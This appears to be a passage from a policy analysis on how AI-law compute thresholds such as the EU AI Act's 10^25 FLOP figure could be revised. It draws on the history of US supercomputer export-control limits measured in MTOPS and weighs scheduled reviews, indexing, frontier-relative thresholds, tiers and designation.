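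GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted seven revisions between 1993 and January 2002 (*Export Controls*, 2002). The table shows the last six, as they applied to civilian buyers in tier 3.

| Date | New limit in MTOPS | What officials were responding to |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | A Stanford study that judged powerful computers uncontrollable |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Faster processors expected by mid-2000 |
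| February 2000 | 20,000 | Mass-market processors expected within six months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Eight-processor computers expected in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Better technology and more foreign supply |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | A forecast that 32-processor servers would soon be common |

The 1996 limit lasted three and a half years, although GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the Stanford study lacked evidence for its conclusion. The government then raised the limit four times in less than 18 months.

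Officials relied heavily on the computer industry's forecasts and tended to set the limit just above them. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) gives an estimate of 12,251 MTOPS for a computer with eight of the Intel processors due by July 2000, and the new limit was 12,300. In August 2000 the government expected computers with 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so it set the limit at 28,000.

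A 1997 law slowed part of this process. Exporters had to notify the government of sales of computers above a related limit. Before raising that limit, the president had to justify the increase to Congress and then wait, at first for 180 days and later for 60. According to *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of a Commerce Department report, the notification limit announced in August 2000 took effect on 28 February 2001, and the next one replaced it 20 days later.

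The increase to 190,000 MTOPS took about five months, starting with a letter from an industry coalition in August 2001. Officials predicted that ten companies would be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors by early 2002. In May 2002, GAO found that only one of them, Unisys, was making such a server. The Commerce Department had not done its own study of foreign supply, and its officials said the industry had made its case informally. Demand was also small, as exporters applied for 16 licences in 2001 for computers at or above the old limit, and the department approved 15.

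The United States also acted alone. It normally agreed such limits with the other members of the 33-country Wassenaar Arrangement, but they kept theirs at 28,000. A similar mismatch could arise with AI if California changed its 10^26 figure while New York, Illinois and South Korea did not.

### Limits based on what officials could control

In 1999 the government concluded that computers of every speed had significant military uses, so no limit could separate dangerous machines from harmless ones. It raised the limits because it thought the faster computers were too widely available to control.

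Many of the newly exempt machines could do military work. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) cites a study that identified 172 military applications run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of these, 47 ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range the August 2000 increase exempted for civilian buyers. A 2001 study by the National Nuclear Security Administration found that an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers, and by January 2002 the limit was 190,000 MTOPS.

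The government had a reasonable argument for raising the limits anyway. If a buyer can get the same performance elsewhere, a licence requirement costs American companies sales without making anyone safer. Engineers had linked ordinary, uncontrolled computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit was 28,000. The State Department thought clustering had made effective control impossible, but a Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster was not as capable as a single powerful computer.

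The same argument applies to AI models that anyone can download. Once such a model has a certain hacking skill, strict security for the next model with that skill does less to keep the skill from criminals. This is a reason to raise a threshold for duties meant to stop an ability from spreading, but a weaker reason to drop incident reporting, because regulators can still learn from the reports how people are misusing these models.

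### Replacing the unit of measurement

Officials took much longer to replace the unit, MTOPS, than to change the number. At a meeting in December 1997, experts from government, industry and universities found that MTOPS ratings could differ from computers' actual performance by a factor of two. By 2000 officials and companies agreed that the measure was out of date, but the government still used it for the 2002 increase. The Commerce Department told GAO that replacing it would require changing the law.

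The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) finally replaced the old formula. The old formula counted calculations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then do very quickly for sound and video, so it overstated their usefulness for science by up to a factor of two. It also did not distinguish ordinary computers from vector computers, specialised machines that were more valuable for military work.

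The new formula counts only high-precision floating-point operations. It multiplies the peak speed by 0.9 for vector processors and by 0.3 for others. The government set the new limit at 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, so a vector computer reached it at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and a non-vector computer at 2.5 trillion.

The United States proposed the new limit in April 2005, the other Wassenaar countries agreed to it in December, and the American rule took effect in April 2006. This last stage took a year, but it ended more than eight years after the 1997 meeting. Experts had suggested other measures from 1999 onwards, but each was either hard to define or required companies to reveal more confidential data.

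An AI law could face the same difficulty if its definition of training compute becomes outdated. For example, an operation used for reinforcement learning may add much more capability than one used for pre-training, and lawmakers may later want to weight the two differently. They could make that change faster if the counting method were set in regulations rather than in an Act.

Changing one threshold can also make a related figure obsolete. One American rule exempted computers of 500 MTOPS or less from a review procedure. This made sense while export controls began at 260 MTOPS, but after the starting point rose to 2,000 in 1998, no controlled computer could qualify for the exemption. The Bureau of Industry and Security admitted that this figure had been "repeatedly overlooked" in earlier revisions.

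A law can define one threshold as a fraction of another, so that it changes when the other is updated. For example, the EU's fallback threshold for modified models is a third of the threshold for systemic risk.

### Later increases and the chip rules

The limit continued to rise after 2006. The Wassenaar countries agreed to an increase in December 2009, but the president did not send Congress the required report until February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. After another agreement in 2015, the report followed in June 2016, according to Visual Compliance's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*.

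In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced controls on AI chips sold to China, based on both their computing performance and how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia then designed the A800, a version of the A100 whose slower connections put it outside the controls. A year later the bureau dropped connection speed from its test.

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Changing the performance limit would not have prevented these rentals, because the chips were already above it.

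### The dispute over the EU's threshold

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this by delegated act, without a new law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. But Article 51 sets no deadline for the Commission to act.

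In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the classification. The Commission planned to brief governments that September and preferred to keep the issue separate from its broader effort to simplify EU digital rules.

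Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would have left only two of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list above it. The effect might not have lasted, since *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projected 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028.

In February 2026, a change to the threshold seemed likely. An internal Commission document tentatively scheduled a delegated act on the threshold for that year, according to press reports summarised in Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). The document gave low priority to clarifying the other criteria for designating models. If the Commission raised the threshold first, it would rely more on designation to cover dangerous models below the threshold before it had settled how designation should work.

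By April the Commission still had not committed to an update. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI* (2026) that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. The regulation amending the AI Act entered into force on 27 July, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026), but it left the threshold unchanged.

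Pressure to revise the threshold continued in September, when Bertin Martens of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, told Taiwan's Central News Agency that lawmakers had set the figure three years earlier and needed to look at it again. He expected hundreds of models to pass it within a few years and did not know how the Commission would supervise them. 聯合新聞網 published the interview as *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*.

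In both the American and European disputes, much of the pressure was to raise the threshold. Companies just above a threshold know that it applies to them and have a reason to ask for a higher one, while the people a lower threshold might protect, such as future victims of a cyberattack, usually do not know that it would help them.

### Scheduled reviews and expiry dates

A scheduled review would fill the gap in Article 51 by making officials reconsider the threshold at a set time, such as every January. They would have to publish their reasons even if they left the figure unchanged.

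The American experience shows that a duty to give reasons does not guarantee good ones. The president's reports had to cover foreign supply, military uses and the effect on national security. GAO repeatedly found them incomplete, but the increases went ahead.

GAO's *President’s Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that auditors could not tell why officials had preferred 0.75 to the other limits they considered, because the officials had not recorded how they reached the decision. The Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers with extensive conditions since the 2002 increase in the limit. Under the new limit, exporters could have sold all but one of them to countries such as China and Russia without a licence.

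A British law could require ministers to publish their data and calculations before each change to the threshold, including compute estimates for the models near it. Outsiders could then repeat the calculations. The National Physical Laboratory could check the measurements, but ministers would still set the threshold.

An expiry date puts more pressure on officials because the threshold lapses unless they renew it, but it can also create a gap in the law. The Export Administration Act, the legal basis for the American controls, expired in August 1994 and again in August 2001. Both times the president kept the controls in force by executive order.

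An AI law could avoid such a gap by keeping the old figure until a new one replaced it, but that would remove most of the pressure on officials to decide. It could instead switch to a stricter default. If the threshold fell from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP whenever officials missed the deadline, developers would have a strong reason to demand a decision on time.

### Automatic indexing

Indexing changes the threshold by a formula, so officials do not have to decide each change. A law might multiply the figure by four every January to follow the growth of the largest training runs, or divide it by three to follow the falling amount of compute needed for a given ability. Developers could calculate the threshold years ahead.

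However, any error in the assumed rate grows over time. If a law assumed that the compute used in the largest training runs would grow fourfold each year, but it only doubled, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years. A threshold that tracked the compute needed to reach a given capability would be even harder to set correctly. Estimates of how much this compute falls each year range from a factor of 1.57 to a factor of ten, and after three years the thresholds based on those two rates would differ by a factor of about 260.

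A threshold can also be indexed to market data. GAO described a proposal from Sandia National Laboratory in which the Commerce Department would check every six months which American processors had entered mass production. The limit would be a multiple of the speed of one such processor. Critics doubted that the sales data would be reliable or that the government could keep up with the market. A US official also objected that the rule would not be based on national security.

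Another proposal was to count processors, for example by requiring a licence for any computer with eight or more. The limit would rise automatically as processors got faster. An AI law could similarly cover any model that used 1,000 leading chips for a year. At full speed, that would be about 10^25 FLOP with A100 chips and 3 × 10^25 with the newer H100s. But experts could not agree on what counted as a processor, and an AI law would have to define "leading chip".

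### A threshold relative to the frontier

A law could cover models that are close to the most advanced ones instead of setting a figure. Some experts proposed a similar rule for computer exports, which would require a licence for any machine fast enough to join a public list of the world's 500 most powerful computers. Supporters expected the speed needed for 500th place to be fairly stable, because one or two new chips would not suddenly change it. But the list relies on information that its contributors report themselves.

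Suppose an AI law covers any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest known training run. In 2026 the largest known run uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and this record grows fourfold a year. That same year, a company uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that can help an amateur make a virus more infectious. The last column assumes that the compute needed to train a model with the same ability falls by a factor of three each year.

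| Year | Largest training run | Threshold | Is the 2026 model covered? | Compute needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | Yes | 4 × 10^25 |
| 2027 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^26 | No | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 2028 | 4.8 × 10^27 | 4.8 × 10^26 | No | 4.4 × 10^24 |

The 2026 model leaves the category within a year, although it can still give the same help. By 2028 a developer could build an equally dangerous model with less than a hundredth of the compute that would trigger the law. Unless society had found better defences against the virus, the rule would have removed the duties even though the danger was no lower.

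GAO raised the same objection to the computer limits in 2006, saying that a computer could be less useful to the US government than newer ones and still have military value for another country. It was responding to the Defense Department, which had argued that many of the exported machines were becoming obsolete because computers last only three to six years.

A law could keep a model in the category until its developer showed that it was no longer dangerous. In this example, the developer of the 2026 model would keep its duties, while a competitor that trained an equally capable model in 2028 with 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP would have none. To treat the two alike, the law would also need a fixed test of the dangerous ability.

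A relative rule can also make one company's legal duties depend on another's training runs. If a competitor completed a run of 10^27 FLOP in late 2026, the threshold would rise immediately from 3 × 10^25 to 10^26. The competitor might keep the run secret, and other companies would then have the wrong figure for the threshold. Using the tenth-largest run instead of the largest would make the threshold steadier, but regulators would need reliable data on more companies.

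### Tiers and designated exceptions

Using several thresholds can make an error in any one less serious. For instance, a developer might have to notify the regulator above 10^24 FLOP, test its model above 10^25, and pay for an outside audit above 10^26. If the middle threshold were slightly too high, the regulator would still know about the models just below it.

However, each extra tier gives officials another figure to maintain. While the American limit for tier 3 rose to 190,000 MTOPS, the limit for tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea, stayed at 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of an Intel 386 processor from the 1980s. The low limit may have been intentional, since tier 4 countries were under near-total restrictions. But in an AI law, if officials forgot to update the lowest threshold, developers could eventually have to register thousands of harmless models.

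Designation deals with exceptions one at a time. American export controls used it alongside performance limits. The Commerce Department kept a list of foreign organisations that might divert technology to weapons programmes, and exporters needed a licence to send any computer, however slow it was, to buyers linked to weapons proliferation.

The EU can designate a dangerous model below 10^25 FLOP without changing the threshold for other models, but assembling the experts took time. The European Commission appointed the Scientific Panel in June 2026, almost two years after the AI Act became law, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. At that meeting, on 23 November, members were still deciding the scope of their initial work on subjects such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

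Designation also requires somebody to notice the model. Experts cannot examine a model they don't know about, and a company that has used little compute may not have to notify anyone.

### How often should officials review the figure?

AI models are improving faster than they were when lawmakers chose the present thresholds. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used the company's internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If other leading developers sped up as much, officials would need to review the threshold every six months instead of every year to keep the same amount of progress between reviews.

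Openly released models set a tighter limit, because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. That figure is based on overall benchmark scores, and the lag can be longer for particular skills. In October, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity.

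Suppose the EU reviewed its threshold every January, took four months to draft a change, and then allowed three months for objections. If a closed model showed a dangerous new ability in February 2027, the next review would begin in January 2028 and the new threshold would apply from August 2028. If open models lagged closed ones by three months, an open model with the same ability would have appeared in May 2027, 15 months before the new threshold applied. Reviews every six months would reduce that gap to nine months, but the period for objections alone would still be as long as the lag between closed and open models.

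To act before the ability spread, a regulator would therefore need powers that did not depend on the next review. It could designate the model, or lawmakers could set in advance the duties for any model that passed a particular test. Regular reviews would still be useful for slower changes, such as growth in the number of harmless models above the threshold.

### Frequent changes and predictable rules

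Developers need to know the rules before they commit money to a training run. In the article that 聯合新聞網 carried, Mario Mariniello, also of Bruegel, told the Central News Agency that uncertainty, including about compliance standards, is a far more serious problem for companies than regulation itself. He was talking about the AI Act as a whole, but a threshold that changed every few months would add to that uncertainty.

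A company might plan a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP when the threshold is 3 × 10^25. If the regulator lowered the threshold to 10^25 halfway through the run, the company would need stronger security for the model. It might have chosen a different data centre or a smaller model if it had known the threshold would change.

The law could apply the threshold in force when training began. A developer could then rely on one figure for the whole run, but some developers might rush to start training before a stricter figure took effect. Because EU guidelines treat later updates as part of the same model, an early start could also protect a developer for years. Limiting that protection to, say, 12 months would reduce the advantage of starting early.

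An increase in the threshold can take effect quickly without disrupting anyone's plans, because it removes duties. Lowering the threshold adds duties and should normally come with several months' notice, unless regulators have found a specific danger that requires faster action.

The burden of frequent changes also depends on what the threshold triggers. A new figure every six months is a minor nuisance if a developer only has to send the regulator a short form. But if the developer has to hire security staff and arrange an annual audit, a threshold that goes down in January and back up in July could leave it paying for protections that the law no longer requires.
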